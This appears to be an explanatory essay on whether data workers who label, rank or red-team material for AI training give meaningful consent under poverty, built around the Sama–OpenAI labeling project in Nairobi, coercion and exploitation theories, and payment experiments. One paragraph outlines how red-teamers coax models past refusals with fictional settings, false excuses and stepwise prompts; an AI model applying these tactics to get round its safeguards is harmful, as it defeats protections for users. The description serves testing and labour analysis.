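# Consent under economic constraint in human data work for AI training

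## The work, its supply chain and what consent requires

Data work is the paid human labor that produces, labels, ranks or checks the material AI companies use to train and test their systems. A data worker may judge whether a passage of text describes a crime, pick the better of two chatbot answers, or try to provoke a model into giving dangerous advice. Much of this work is dull and harmless, but some workers spend whole shifts reading about or looking at rape, torture and suicide, and some of them say it has left them with lasting psychological injuries. Many took the job because they could find little other work. They did agree to it, and philosophers, economists, clinicians and courts have considered how far that agreement counts as consent.

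### Sama and OpenAI in Nairobi, 2021–2022

In November 2021 OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of snippets of text to Sama, a San Francisco data-labeling firm with offices in Kenya. OpenAI needed labeled examples to train software to recognize toxic language. Some of the snippets described child sexual abuse, bestiality, murder, suicide and torture in graphic detail. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reconstructed the project for TIME from hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and from interviews with four Sama employees. Three contracts, worth about $200,000 in total, dealt with violence, hate speech and sexual abuse. Each subject had its own team, and the teams had about 36 workers between them.

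OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. The most junior labelers, who made up most of the teams, took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax, and the quality analysts who checked their labels could earn up to $2. A junior labeler's basic salary was 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month, and Sama added a monthly bonus of about $70 because the material was explicit. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52 an hour, though the comparison is rough if that figure is before tax. Sama gave Perrigo a higher pay range, $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax, and said the $12.50 also had to cover infrastructure, benefits and team leaders. Three employees remembered a target of 150 to 250 passages per nine-hour shift, but Sama said it was 70.

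In 2023 four former workers petitioned Kenya's parliament on behalf of the team. They wrote that their contracts "did not describe sufficiently the nature of the job", according to Citizen Digital's *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation*. Rowe (2023), in *‘It’s destroyed me completely’*, put the number of moderators on the account at 51 and reported their complaint that nobody had adequately warned them how brutal the texts would be. One petitioner, Richard Mathenge, said the passages grew longer and more disturbing as the project went on. Kantrowitz (2023), in *He Helped Train ChatGPT. It Traumatized Him*, reports that Sama first had Mathenge label images for self-driving cars, then moved him to the OpenAI texts when that project ended.

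Sama replied that its workers could see licensed therapists at any time, alone or in groups. All four of Perrigo's interviewees called the sessions rare and unhelpful. OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It said it had understood that workers could opt out of any task without penalty and that their exposure to explicit material would be limited. OpenAI also told the trade publication ITWeb Africa that such work should be done "humanely and willingly" (*OpenAI responds to Kenya’s ‘toxic work’ petition*). Payslips and contracts support the pay figures. The evidence for what Sama told people before they started comes mainly from workers who were seeking an official inquiry, although the replies from Sama that Perrigo and Rowe printed address pay, therapy and notice but not the warnings.

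In February 2022 Sama began a pilot to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI, some of them illegal under US law. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication for the illegal images. Within weeks Sama had canceled all its OpenAI work, eight months ahead of schedule. Employees told Perrigo that managers also cited a critical TIME article about Sama's moderation work for Facebook as a reason. Most of the labelers moved to other projects without the $70 bonus, and the rest lost their jobs. One labeler recalled the meeting where Sama said it no longer wanted to expose its staff to such content: "We replied that for us, it was a way to provide for our families."

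### What the workers do

Content moderation means reviewing posts, images, video or model outputs and deciding which of them break a set of rules. On a social network, a user or a program flags an item, which joins a queue until a moderator opens it, compares it with the written guidelines and chooses an action. The Guardian (2024) described a Meta moderator in Nairobi whose employer expected a decision every 55 seconds over a ten-hour shift, or about 650 decisions if she took no breaks. Vendors also score the decisions. In *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators*, a moderator told the research group AlgorithmWatch that failures in the scoring system had reduced reviewers' bonuses.

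The Nairobi labelers made the same kind of judgment for a different purpose. They read passages and assigned each one to a category, such as child sexual abuse or erotic content. OpenAI then used the labeled passages to train a classifier, a program that estimates which category a new piece of text belongs to. After a worker has read a passage once, the software repeats that kind of judgment on new text millions of times. Developers can use a classifier to check a chatbot's answer before the user sees it, and to remove toxic text from the data that will train later models.

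In preference labeling a worker compares or scores a model's answers so that developers can train it toward the preferred ones. The worker sees a prompt and two or more answers, checks them against instructions about accuracy, helpfulness and safety, and marks the better one. AI Now Institute's *America Already Has an AI Underclass* gives the technical name of the method, reinforcement learning with human feedback (RLHF), and counts OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among its users. In the standard version, the comparisons first train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a numerical score *r*. Training adjusts the scores until they predict the workers' choices, usually by this formula:

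P(worker prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores predict an even split, and a two-point lead for A predicts that workers will choose it about 88 percent of the time. The chatbot then answers many prompts, and an algorithm adjusts it toward answers that the reward model scores highly. Kantrowitz presents the Nairobi labels as part of RLHF, but the documents in Perrigo's account suggest that they were for the classifier. The difference may be slight for the worker, because teaching a model to handle violent and sexual prompts also requires someone to compare answers to them.

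Red-teaming means trying to make an AI system produce harmful output in order to find its faults. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025) classes it as verification, the part of data work that checks what a finished model does. A red-teamer usually starts from a list of forbidden results, such as instructions for a weapon or a sexual story about a child. She writes a prompt, reads the reply and, if the model refuses, tries again with a fictional setting, a false excuse or a series of innocent-looking steps. When an attempt works, she saves the conversation and rates how serious the failure is. Developers count the successful attacks to decide whether a model is ready for release. They can also pair each attack with the answer the model should have given, add the pair to the training data, and run the old attacks again on the next version. Unlike moderators, who review harmful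 material made by other people, red-teamers have to think it up themselves and often have to play the person who wants it.

### From AI company to worker

A vendor, either an outsourcing firm or a labor platform, usually operates between the AI company and the worker. The task designer, a researcher or employee who writes the task, decides what workers will see and what they are told about it. The vendor recruits, pays and supervises the workers. In the Nairobi case, OpenAI chose the texts, while Sama provided the labelers' contracts, targets and counselors. When one labeler could not tell whether a story counted as sexual violence, she had to send the question to OpenAI's researchers, and the document Perrigo saw contains no answer.

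*The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* argues that this arrangement lets AI producers benefit from the work while avoiding responsibility for managing it and setting wages. OpenAI's reply about Sama fits that description fairly well. The arrangement also creates a problem for consent, because the people who know the content best never meet the people who will read it. A promise made higher up the supply chain can fail to reach the workers, as may have happened with the right to opt out in Nairobi.

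*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) traces these links across the continent and finds that the outsourcing centers there mainly serve North American and European companies. The study finds poor conditions across firms and countries, and concludes that the supply chain itself produces them. Low local wages would also explain part of why conditions are so similar. The study attributes outsiders' limited knowledge of the chain to the sector's secrecy, which also makes it hard to say how many people do data work worldwide. Partial figures from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of who they are.

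The Nairobi labelers were employees of an outsourcing vendor, working set shifts under contract. Fairwork (2025), a University of Oxford project that scores companies on labor standards, counted more than 3,000 Sama workers in Kenya and about 300 in Uganda. By then Sama had left content moderation for data annotation and model evaluation. In August 2025 it raised its lowest Kenyan salary to 30,805 shillings ($238) a month, still below independent estimates of a living wage for someone with dependents. It offered no permanent contracts, even to workers with several years of service. Fairwork gave the company three out of ten. Sama had refused to allow access to its sites or a company-wide survey, so the assessment relies on 32 interviews, which Fairwork does not present as a representative sample.

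Such jobs depend on the client's contract. In 2026 Sama cut more than 1,100 jobs, roughly a third of the Kenyan workforce that Fairwork had counted, after its contract with Meta ended (allAfrica, *Sama to Cut Over 1,100 Jobs in Nairobi After Meta Contract Ends*). By November the company was winding down and blamed the lawsuits against it (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*).

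A crowdworker takes tasks one at a time through an online platform, usually as a contractor, and has no shift or salary. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) reports that most data workers in poorer countries enter the industry this way, through platforms such as Microworkers and Appen that treat them as independent "work providers". One American company, Hive, draws on around 700,000 gig workers. Surge AI, which supplies several leading AI companies, had $1.2 billion in revenue in 2024 and 110 employees in 2025, a count that evidently excludes most of its labelers. Kenyans who worked for Remotasks, a platform owned by the American firm Scale AI, told CBS News that it sometimes closed their accounts the day before payday. The company said it had paid for all work that followed its guidelines. It shut down the Kenyan accounts in March 2024.

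Expert contractors are newer to the industry. As models have improved, vendors such as Mercor have recruited doctors, lawyers, programmers and scientists to write hard problems and grade the answers, often at professional rates. These people can generally earn a living elsewhere, but their position is not secure either. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) describes contractors who lost their places on ChatGPT projects after using AI to complete evaluation tasks. A skilled trade in a rich country also does not guarantee expert pay. Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reposts a newspaper investigation of the people who train Google's AI. The investigation opens with a technical writer in Texas, and its headline calls such workers "overworked, underpaid".

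### What consent requires

Informed consent is voluntary agreement by a person who has adequate information and understands it. The standard comes from research ethics, where a US national commission's 1979 Belmont Report set out these three conditions for experiments with human participants. Employers do not normally have to meet this standard. The argument for applying it to some data work is that the task itself may harm the worker's mental health in ways an applicant would not guess from the job title.

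Adequate information about a labeling job would include the kind of material, the amount per shift, the known health risks, the pay and how to leave. Understanding requires more than an accurate contract, because a recruit can read the words "graphic content" and still have no idea what 200 passages a day will be like by the third month. Voluntariness means that nobody controls the decision by threats, deception or manipulation. Theories of coercion and exploitation differ on whether a lack of other options can also make a choice involuntary.

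Consent to continuing work must also be revocable. A participant in a medical study may leave at any time without penalty, and the same reasoning applies to a job where exposure accumulates and the material can change. Mathenge's agreement to label pictures of traffic could hardly cover what came afterwards. Withdrawing can reduce a worker's pay, however. A junior labeler in Nairobi who moved off the explicit texts lost $70 of her $240 monthly pay, before commission. One could call that a penalty or the end of a premium for work she no longer did, but with so little to spare, she would feel the loss the same way.

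A worker is under economic constraint when her outside option, the best thing she could do instead of accepting the job, would leave her badly off. Constraint comes in degrees and depends on her circumstances, not on what a recruiter tells her. Missing information is a separate defect, and each can occur without the other. The Texan technical writer came to work on Google's AI through a recruiter who offered a vague job title, which can happen to someone who isn't poor. *In Kenya's slums, they're doing our digital dirty work* (Cockerell, 2025) describes James Oyange, a Kenyan who took what he thought was a customer service job in a call center and learned only after he started that he would be moderating violent content. The Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers study their own workplaces, published a report on Syrian refugees in Lebanon titled "If I Had Another Job, I Would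 Not Accept Data Annotation Tasks". A worker who says this may know exactly what the job involves and accept it only because she has no other.

In Nairobi both defects seem to have been present, at different times. If the workers' account is right, they lacked information at the start. By February 2022 they had been reading the texts for months, and some still wanted to keep the work. A fuller warning, before they agreed, of the harm the task might do them would have helped with the earlier problem but not the later one. Mathenge told Kantrowitz that any job was "a blessing in itself" during the pandemic, when weighing the drawbacks first would have been a luxury.

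When is a data worker's consent meaningful, and does valid consent make the work permissible? These are separate questions, since safety law forbids some working conditions even if the worker has agreed to them. Data work adds a complication because its benefits go largely to strangers. Mophat Okinyi, who checked labels on the OpenAI project and says he lost his health and his marriage because of it, compared himself to a soldier, telling Rowe that "soldiers take bullets for the good of the people". In an interview for The Journal, a business podcast, he said he was proud of having helped to make ChatGPT safe, and then asked, "Was my input worth what I received in return?"

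## Does the lack of a better option invalidate consent?

Philosophers have mostly discussed this question about poor people who join medical trials for the money. Their theories also apply to data work, but the theories differ sharply, so it helps to apply each to the same hypothetical worker.

Grace, a hypothetical worker, can choose between two jobs, each 45 hours a week. Cleaning offices is safe and pays $1.20 an hour, or $54 a week. A vendor offers her $2.00 an hour, or $90 a week, to label violent text for an AI company. Her household needs $75 a week for rent, food and school fees. The recruiter shows her samples and truthfully tells her that one labeler in ten develops a lasting trauma disorder. (This figure, like the others, is invented.) Grace dislikes the labeling work enough to want at least 60 cents an hour more than cleaning pays, or $1.80, so she accepts the vendor's offer.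 If cleaning paid $1.67 an hour, just enough to cover her bills, she would turn the vendor down.

### Threats, offers and baselines

On the standard account of coercion, Grace's consent is valid. The basic idea is that threats coerce and genuine offers do not. Robert Nozick set it out in a 1969 essay, and Alan Wertheimer developed it in *Coercion* (1987). A robber proposes to make the victim worse off for refusing, whereas Grace would only stay where she was if she refused the vendor's offer. *Paying Research Participants* (Largent and Fernandez Lynch, 2017) adopts a more exact version that Wertheimer later wrote with Franklin Miller. On that version, A coerces B in the sense that invalidates consent only if A proposes to violate B's rights or break an obligation to B should B refuse, and B has no reasonable alternative to accepting. Grace may well lack a reasonable alternative, but nobody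 has threatened her.

Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer then depends on the baseline, the situation used to judge whether refusing would leave someone worse off. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and proposes to skip a beating in return for a favor. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick used the moral baseline here because the slave would prefer what morality requires. Wertheimer and Miller always use the rights of the person receiving the proposal as the baseline. On their view, a prosecutor who proposes a lenient sentence in return for a guilty plea does not coerce the defendant, since a trial would violate no right. A doctor whom the state employs to treat patients for free does coerce a patient by demanding a fee, even though a patient who refuses is no sicker than before.

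Perhaps Grace has a right to more than $54 a week, and her government owes her that. Millum and Garnett (2019), in *How Payment for Research Participation Can Be Coercive*, grant that a person's poverty may violate her rights, but they deny that researchers who offer her money threaten those rights, unless the researchers had a duty to relieve her poverty. The vendor had no such duty when Grace applied, but it has obligations to her once it employs her. Suppose her contract lets her refuse any text without penalty, as OpenAI said it had understood the workers in Nairobi could. A manager who tells her to read a text or lose a bonus she has already earned is then making a threat, even on the strictest version of the account.

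If the recruiter had called the job "data entry" and hidden the violence, Grace would still have faced no threat, but her consent would have been invalid because she didn't know what the work involved. All the theories discussed here can accept that conclusion.

Whether a threat of deportation is coercive can depend on the baseline used. Suppose Grace is a migrant without a valid permit, and a manager says he will report her if she stops labeling violent text. Being reported would leave her worse off than she is now, so on a status quo baseline he coerces her. On a rights baseline, it depends on whether she has a right to his silence, and the law may allow him to report her. Blackmail raises the same difficulty, since an adulterer has no right to other people's silence, yet a blackmailer who threatens to expose him seems to coerce him. In their *Response to Open Peer Commentaries* (2020),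 Millum and Garnett acknowledge this as a general problem for the rights-based account and leave it unsolved. Grace's case also counts against that account, unless using the immigration authorities to control a worker itself violates her rights.

Finally, suppose the AI company had paid other employers in the district not to hire people like Grace. In *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981), the philosopher David Zimmerman imagined a man who kidnaps someone, leaves him on an island and then offers him a badly paid job in a factory there. Zimmerman held that the kidnapper coerces his victim, whereas a second factory owner who makes the same offer but had no part in the kidnapping only exploits him. Largent, Emanuel and Fernandez Lynch, who firmly defend payment, take a similar view in *Filthy Lucre or Fitting Offer?* (2019). They reject the charge of coercion on the condition that the people making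 the offer did not remove the other options. It therefore matters why a worker's alternatives are bad, as well as how bad they are.

### Subjection to another person's will

Many people who review research for a living disagree with the philosophers. In a survey that Millum and Garnett cite, 65 percent of ethics committee members, researchers and others agreed that a payment is coercive if people would not take part without it, a test that would make nearly every wage coercive. When the question described participants who feel they have no reasonable alternative, 82 percent agreed.

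Millum and Garnett think the respondents confused two concepts. One is consent-undermining coercion, which Wertheimer and Miller define. The other is coercion as subjection, a loss of freedom that leaves consent valid. A person suffers it when she acts to avoid something she considers unacceptably bad, someone else got her to act by helping to make this her only way of avoiding it, and that other person's purposes are not simply her own. Grace meets all three conditions because she cannot otherwise pay her bills, the vendor supplied her only way to pay them, and it wants labels to sell while she wants to pay for school. An American student who accepts $5,000 to spend up to ten days in a hospital for an influenza study usually does not, because the student could refuse and merely take on more debt.

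A worker's purposes can partly overlap with the company's. A labeler who took the job to make chatbots safer would be less subject to the company's will. Mophat Okinyi's pride in the Nairobi work would count as this kind of overlap only if making chatbots safer was one of his reasons for doing it.

Millum and Garnett treat subjection as one harm among others, which sufficient benefits can outweigh. They imagine a study of immune disorders that gives HIV patients lifesaving drugs they could not get elsewhere. A patient who does not care about the research must serve the researchers' purposes or probably die, yet the study seems clearly permissible. On this view, the size of the payment does not affect whether there is subjection. Cutting Grace's wage to $1.85 would leave her just as dependent on the vendor. So would a wage of $6.00, but it would compensate her for the loss of freedom.

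*Freedom From Subjection to the Will of Others* (London, 2019) argues that coercion and subjection may not be separate concepts. If everyone has a right not to be subjected to another's will, an offer that subjects Grace violates that right and so meets the standard definition of coercion. London adds that even without such a right, consent has to be free as well as informed, and that Millum and Garnett themselves describe subjection as a kind of unfreedom. Millum and Garnett reply that if London were right, nobody could permissibly run the HIV study. They also point out that most decisions fall short of perfect autonomy, so a theory of consent has to specify which shortfalls matter.

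The HIV study shows that subjection does not always invalidate consent, but it is a favorable example because the patients receive lifesaving treatment and undergo no invasive research procedures. Grace, by contrast, gains $36 a week and runs a one-in-ten risk of lasting illness. Millum and Garnett concede that some particularly bad cases of subjection may invalidate consent, but they do not say how bad a case must be.

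Largent and colleagues object to the account on the grounds that researchers who find people in poverty did not "make it true" that joining a study is their only way out, and so have not subjected them to anything. Millum and Garnett reply that presenting an offer better than all the alternatives is enough to count as subjecting someone. The objection has some force when Grace is hired, since the vendor has added an option and removed none. It is weaker three months later, when a manager can give her worse texts or more of them, knowing that she still cannot live on $54.

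Jill Fisher, a sociologist of medicine, introduced the term structural coercion for cases where social, economic and political conditions push people into research without anyone threatening them. Nyirenda, Sariola and colleagues (2020), in *Structural coercion in the context of community engagement in global health research*, looked for it in three medical research projects in Malawi, using observation, 43 interviews and 17 group discussions. Some participants joined to get better health care than the public clinics could give them. The paper also draws on Patricia Kingori's idea of an "empty choice", made when research is the most practical way to get income or treatment. But some villagers mistook the studies for government programs and thought they could not refuse, and community leaders pressured others. A higher income alone would not have solved these problems of information and authority.

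Structural coercion also makes it harder to say who should act. Danielle Wenner, another commentator, objected that Millum and Garnett allow the powerful to dominate the poor as long as they pay well. Millum and Garnett replied that society should remove the poverty, and that individual researchers still need to know what to do in the meantime. Under their answer, the vendor could hire Grace if it paid her generously, but it would also have to treat her poverty as partly its own concern.

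### Choices with no acceptable alternative

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people with no property to live on are forced to sell their labor, even if nobody stops them from refusing, because they have no acceptable alternative. A person can be forced to do only what she is free to do, so being free to take a job doesn't rule out being forced to take it. In *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983), Cohen also described ten people in a locked room with a key that will let only one of them out. Each is free to leave, as long as the others stay. Similarly, if Grace's district had a single vacancy at a bank, any one labeler might get it, but that would not show that labelers in general have another option.

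Nozick, by contrast, held that a person with only bad options still chooses voluntarily if the people who narrowed those options acted within their rights. Olsaretti (1998), in *Freedom, Force and Choice*, rejects this definition. Applied to Grace, the definition has an odd consequence. Her decision to label text might not be voluntary if she had once owned a shop and a thief had emptied it, but it would be voluntary if she had lost the shop to lawful competition, even though she would need the money just as badly.

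Olsaretti gives a different account in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, where a choice is not voluntary if a person makes it because she has no acceptable alternative, judged by an objective standard of well-being. Olsaretti (2009), in *The free market, force and choice*, distinguishes voluntariness from freedom. Someone who lives in a city surrounded by desert may be free to leave, but she does not stay voluntarily if she stays only because the desert would kill her. On this account, Grace's choice is not voluntary, because cleaning would leave her $21 a week short and she would refuse the labeling if cleaning met her household's needs. If her household needed only $50, the same choice at the same wage would be voluntary. Her choice can be non-voluntary even if no one threatens her or intends to control her, and whether she resents the job or is delighted to have it makes no difference.

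The usual objection comes from medicine. Largent and Fernandez Lynch describe a woman who will probably die of breast cancer within a year unless she has surgery. She has no acceptable alternative, but it would be absurd to say that she cannot consent to the operation. If she can consent, a lack of alternatives is not enough to invalidate Grace's consent.

This is a strong objection to treating voluntariness in Olsaretti's sense as a condition of valid consent. Olsaretti herself is mainly concerned with voluntariness as a condition for holding people responsible for their choices. The patient's consent permits the surgeon to operate, but it does not follow that the patient ought to bear all the losses if something goes wrong. Similarly, Grace's signature could permit the vendor to send her violent text without making her responsible for her own treatment if she becomes ill.

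Another objection, from Econlib's *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*, is that acceptability is a matter of degree, whereas Olsaretti needs a yes or no. If Grace needs $75, it would be strange for her choice to become voluntary when the weekly pay for cleaning rises from $74 to $75. The objection is weaker if the issue is who should pay for her treatment, because people can split a cost in any proportion. Permission is harder to divide, since the vendor is either allowed to give her the texts or not.

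### Undue inducement and independent review

According to the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, an offer is an undue inducement only if it meets four conditions: the person wants what is offered, the offer is excessive or irresistible, it causes her to judge badly, and her bad judgment exposes her to a substantial risk of serious harm. Emanuel's *Ending Concerns about Undue Inducement* (2004) argues that an ethical medical trial can never meet all four, because it excludes such a risk from the start. Paying someone $1,000 does not make participation unreasonable if it would have been reasonable unpaid, so when participation is unreasonable, the problem is the risk and not the money.

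Largent and Fernandez Lynch's other 2017 article, *Paying Research Participants: The Outsized Influence of “Undue Influence”*, finds two exceptions. A study may be reasonable for most people but unreasonable for a particular person, such as a concert pianist facing a small risk of numb fingers. People may also lie to get past rules meant to protect them. Both could happen in Grace's job. If she had survived a violent attack, the texts might be much more dangerous for her than for other labelers, and the extra $36 a week would give her a reason to hide the attack from whoever screened her.

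In other respects, undue inducement describes Grace's case badly. Two dollars an hour is not excessive by any ordinary measure, and she has weighed the risk clearly. Even if the vendor offered $20 and she stopped thinking about the risk, by Emanuel's argument the problem would still be the one-in-ten chance of illness. Reducing the wage to $2 would leave that risk in place and shift it to someone who needed the money more.

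The argument relies on independent review. Before a medical trial starts, an independent committee has to decide that the risks are as low as the trial's purpose allows and reasonable for the participants, and under US rules it may not count their pay as a benefit. Most data work has no comparable review. No outside body has to approve the texts in Grace's queue, the number she will read in a day or the help available afterwards. Largent and colleagues write that if oversight cannot reliably keep risks reasonable, it would be wrong to invite people to take part, whatever the pay. Anyone who applies Emanuel's conclusion to data work therefore has to show first that someone independent has limited the risk.

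Largent and Fernandez Lynch also object to what they call research exceptionalism, the belief that paying people to take risks is more suspect in research than elsewhere. They reject nine arguments for it. Like research, police work is risky and commercial fishing benefits others. Mortgages, like consent forms, are hard to understand. Nobody says that society should pay firefighters less to protect their judgment. They conclude that if a poor person can validly accept a dangerous job, that person can also validly accept money to join a trial.

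This comparison has to be reversed for data work, and it then proves less. Largent and Fernandez Lynch acknowledge the possible reply that risky jobs get too little scrutiny. They set it aside because they are writing about research, where they want to keep strong protections, including committee review. They argue that research payments deserve no more suspicion than wages, but that gives no reason to think the conditions behind Grace's wage are acceptable.

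### The dispute over payment caps

Lamkin and Elliott (2018) reported that the dominant view among research ethicists was still that payments should stay low so as not to tempt people into risking their health. *Pursuing Fair and Just Compensation for Research Participants*, an open letter of July 2025 (Abadie, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), attacks this view. It argues that undue influence is rare and underpayment common, and that capping payments leaves a study's risks in place but shifts them toward poorer people, who will accept less money. If there are doubts about whether participants understand a study, it recommends that researchers improve the consent process. Its 64 signatories include Millum, Largent and Fisher, who disagree about whether an offer can coerce but agree that low payments do harm.

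Al, Brehaut and colleagues (2026), in *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives*, argue for limiting incentives, which they define as any payment beyond covering expenses and compensating for time and burdens. A large incentive may be irresistible to someone who strongly prefers not to take part. She may understand the risks perfectly and still feel, on reflection, that the decision was not really hers. They also worry that large incentives would attract mainly the poor. They suggest a €100 limit on incentives until there are better data, and propose looking for the problem by measuring how many participants regret joining or drop out.

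Al and colleagues' proposal gives little support to anyone who wants to hold down wages in data work. Grace's pay and Sama's bonus for explicit material both compensate workers for their time and for an unpleasant task, and Al and colleagues accept that too little compensation can be exploitative. They also hold research to a higher standard of voluntariness than ordinary work, partly because people have a special interest in deciding what happens to their bodies. One might ask why that interest should cover giving a blood sample but not developing a lasting trauma disorder. Experiments have so far found little sign that large payments impair people's judgment.

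### Exploitation with consent

Wertheimer defined exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone and argued that it can happen even when both sides gain and consent. Largent and Fernandez Lynch illustrate this with a neighbor, Cate, who agrees to clear snow from a driveway for $10. She knows a fair price would be $50, but she would rather have $10 than nothing. Her consent is valid and she is better off, but she still gets a bad deal.

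Suppose the vendor could pay Grace up to $5.00 an hour and still break even. She would accept $1.80, so each hour of labeling creates a gain of $3.20. At a wage of $2.00, she gets 20 cents of that gain and the vendor gets $3.00. If they split it equally, her wage would be $3.40. Even that wage reflects her poverty, because it depends on the lowest wage she would accept. If cleaning paid $1.67, she would want at least $2.27 for labeling, and an equal split would put her wage at about $3.64.

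Wertheimer preferred a different standard of fairness, the price an idealized competitive market would produce. This standard avoids rewarding a seller who takes advantage of a buyer's emergency, but it may not help Grace. If hundreds of people in her city wanted the work and dozens of vendors competed for them, the wage could still settle near $2.00, and by this standard no one would be exploiting her. Largent and Fernandez Lynch suggest paying research participants what people in the area usually get for similar burdens, whether or not a given participant could find such work. Where most available work is badly paid, their approach also gives a low figure. A critic who thinks $2.00 is unfair whatever the local wage needs a standard that does not depend on the local labor market, such as a living wage or a share of what the client pays.

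Defenders of low offers can reply that the vendor is free to offer Grace nothing, and that since she prefers its offer to nothing, making the offer can't be worse than not making it. Largent and colleagues come close to this argument when they write that poor participants are "entirely better off" for having received an offer.

That depends on the risk. Nine out of ten workers in Grace's position end up $36 a week ahead. The tenth may become too ill to work at all, and for her the offer can easily be worse than no offer. Largent and colleagues describe people who have escaped poverty without taking unacceptably high risks, which again assumes that somebody has checked the risks.

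Someone with no duty to help may still have a duty to help properly if they do help. Joe Horton's *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017) describes two children in a collapsing building. A passerby would lose both arms whether he saved one child or both, so he may do nothing. If he accepts that loss, though, he must not save only one. Similarly, a vendor that may stay out of Grace's city might still have to pay her fairly if it comes. The comparison is imperfect, since higher wages do cost the vendor more.

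Millum and Garnett add that a deal can benefit someone overall and still include an unjustified harm. They imagine a researcher who adds a risky liver biopsy to a well-paid study on the slim chance of finding something interesting. Similarly, if 100 texts a day would train the AI company's classifier as well as 200, giving Grace the other 100 is wrong, even if the job still leaves her better off than cleaning.

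None of these replies shows that someone should forbid the offer. Largent and Fernandez Lynch argue that ethics committees should press for higher pay but not necessarily block a study that exploits people with their consent, since blocking it would deprive the participants of what little they stand to gain. The Nairobi labelers lost income in this way when Sama ended the OpenAI contract.

### What each diagnosis would require

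The theories recommend different repairs, and a repair that works for one problem may do nothing for another.

| Change to Grace's situation | What it repairs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The recruiter discloses a risk that was hidden | Uninformed consent | Her need for the money, the risk and the low wage |
| Labeling pays $3.40 instead of $2.00 | Much of the exploitation; some compensation for subjection | The risk, and her inability to refuse |
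| The risk falls from one in ten to one in a thousand | The unreasonable risk behind undue inducement | The low wage, and her inability to refuse |
| Cleaning pays $1.67 instead of $1.20 | Subjection and the lack of an acceptable alternative | The risk to anyone who still takes the job |

Better alternatives would increase Grace's freedom the most, and they would also raise her pay, because the vendor would have to offer more than $2.27 to attract her. But the vendor does not set the wage for cleaning offices. It could instead hire only people who can afford to refuse, which Millum and Garnett list as one way to avoid subjection. They admit that the money would then go to people who need it less, and Grace would be back on $54 a week. The vendor does control the warning, the wage it pays and much of the exposure, and it can change them without waiting for the local economy to improve.

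## Experiments on whether money distorts consent

Undue inducement is partly the psychological claim that a large enough payment makes people judge a risk badly. Researchers can test this by offering people different sums for the same thing and comparing how they decide. Most of the tests come from medicine and the laboratory. In general, higher payments attracted more people without making their decisions worse, but few of those people depended on the money to live.

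### Payment for joining two clinical trials

*Effectiveness and ethics of incentives for research participation* (Halpern, Volpp and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment on payment that was attached to two real clinical trials. One compared ways of helping people with depression stop smoking, and the other tested a walking program for hospital patients. Between 2017 and 2019 the researchers randomly offered each eligible patient no money, a smaller sum or a larger one, and recorded who agreed to take part.

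| Trial | No payment | Smaller payment | Larger payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 47 of 216 (21.8%) | $200: 78 of 217 (35.9%) | $500: 104 of 221 (47.1%) |
| Walking | 98 of 216 (45.4%) | $100: 102 of 212 (48.1%) | $300: 92 of 214 (43.0%) |

Each step up in payment multiplied the odds of enrolling by about 1.7 in the smoking trial, but payment made no clear difference in the walking trial.

Higher enrollment does not in itself show bad judgment, since payment is meant to attract people. To test for undue inducement, Halpern and colleagues also had patients rate the trial's risk on a ten-point scale. If money makes people less sensitive to risk, a high rating should discourage enrollment less when the pay is higher. The researchers measured this with an interaction odds ratio, which compares how strongly perceived risk deters enrollment with and without payment.

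*Evidence for the Ethics of Incentivizing Clinical Trial Enrollment?* (Ngo, Kim and Chiong, 2021), a commentary on the trials, gives an example. Suppose that without payment, 40 percent of people who see little risk enroll, and 25 percent of people who see a high risk do. Their odds of enrolling are 0.67 and 0.33, so seeing a high risk halves the odds, an odds ratio of 0.5. If 40 percent of both groups enroll when they are paid, perceived risk has no effect and the odds ratio is 1. The interaction odds ratio is then 1 / 0.5 = 2.

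Halpern and colleagues used a non-inferiority test with a threshold of 2.0, chosen in advance. They began by assuming that the harmful effect was at least that large, and would reject that only if the upper end of the confidence interval fell below 2.0. The upper limits were 1.15 in the smoking trial and 0.99 in the walking trial. A similar test for unjust inducement, meaning that money draws in poorer people more strongly, gave upper limits of 1.21 and 1.26. Payment also had no significant effect on how long patients spent reading about the risks, how risky they thought the trial was, how well they understood it or how coerced they felt.

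Ngo and colleagues object that many ethicists instead define undue inducement as a distorted perception of risk. If $500 persuaded a patient that a dangerous trial was safe, the patient would rate its risk as low and enroll, and the main test would miss the distortion. Payment had no significant effect on the risk ratings, which answers much of this objection. This is weaker evidence than the main test, however, because a small effect could have gone undetected.

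Their other objection is that the threshold of 2.0 is an ethical choice with no evidence behind it. If 26 percent of the worried patients in their example had enrolled without payment, instead of 25, the same pattern would have counted as acceptable. Halpern and colleagues had checked stricter thresholds, and Physician's Weekly quotes them as saying that the result would have held at 1.6 in the smoking trial and 1.8 in the walking trial. Those figures are higher than the confidence limits would suggest, but either way the result does not depend on the 2.0 threshold.

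The low risk of both trials limits the findings more. Nearly half the patients in the smoking trial thought it carried some risk, but fewer than a tenth of those in the walking trial did, so the walking trial could show little about whether money overcomes fear. Halpern and colleagues recommended looser limits on payment only for low-risk trials and called for tests in riskier ones.

In *Financial incentives to address representativeness in randomized clinical trials* (June 2026), Benson, Patel and colleagues reanalyzed the data by race, sex, education and age. They found that payment was associated with smaller gaps in enrollment between Black and White patients, and suggest that payment may remove barriers to taking part. Someone worried about unjust inducement might instead conclude that money influences a disadvantaged group most, although the original test found no such pattern by income.

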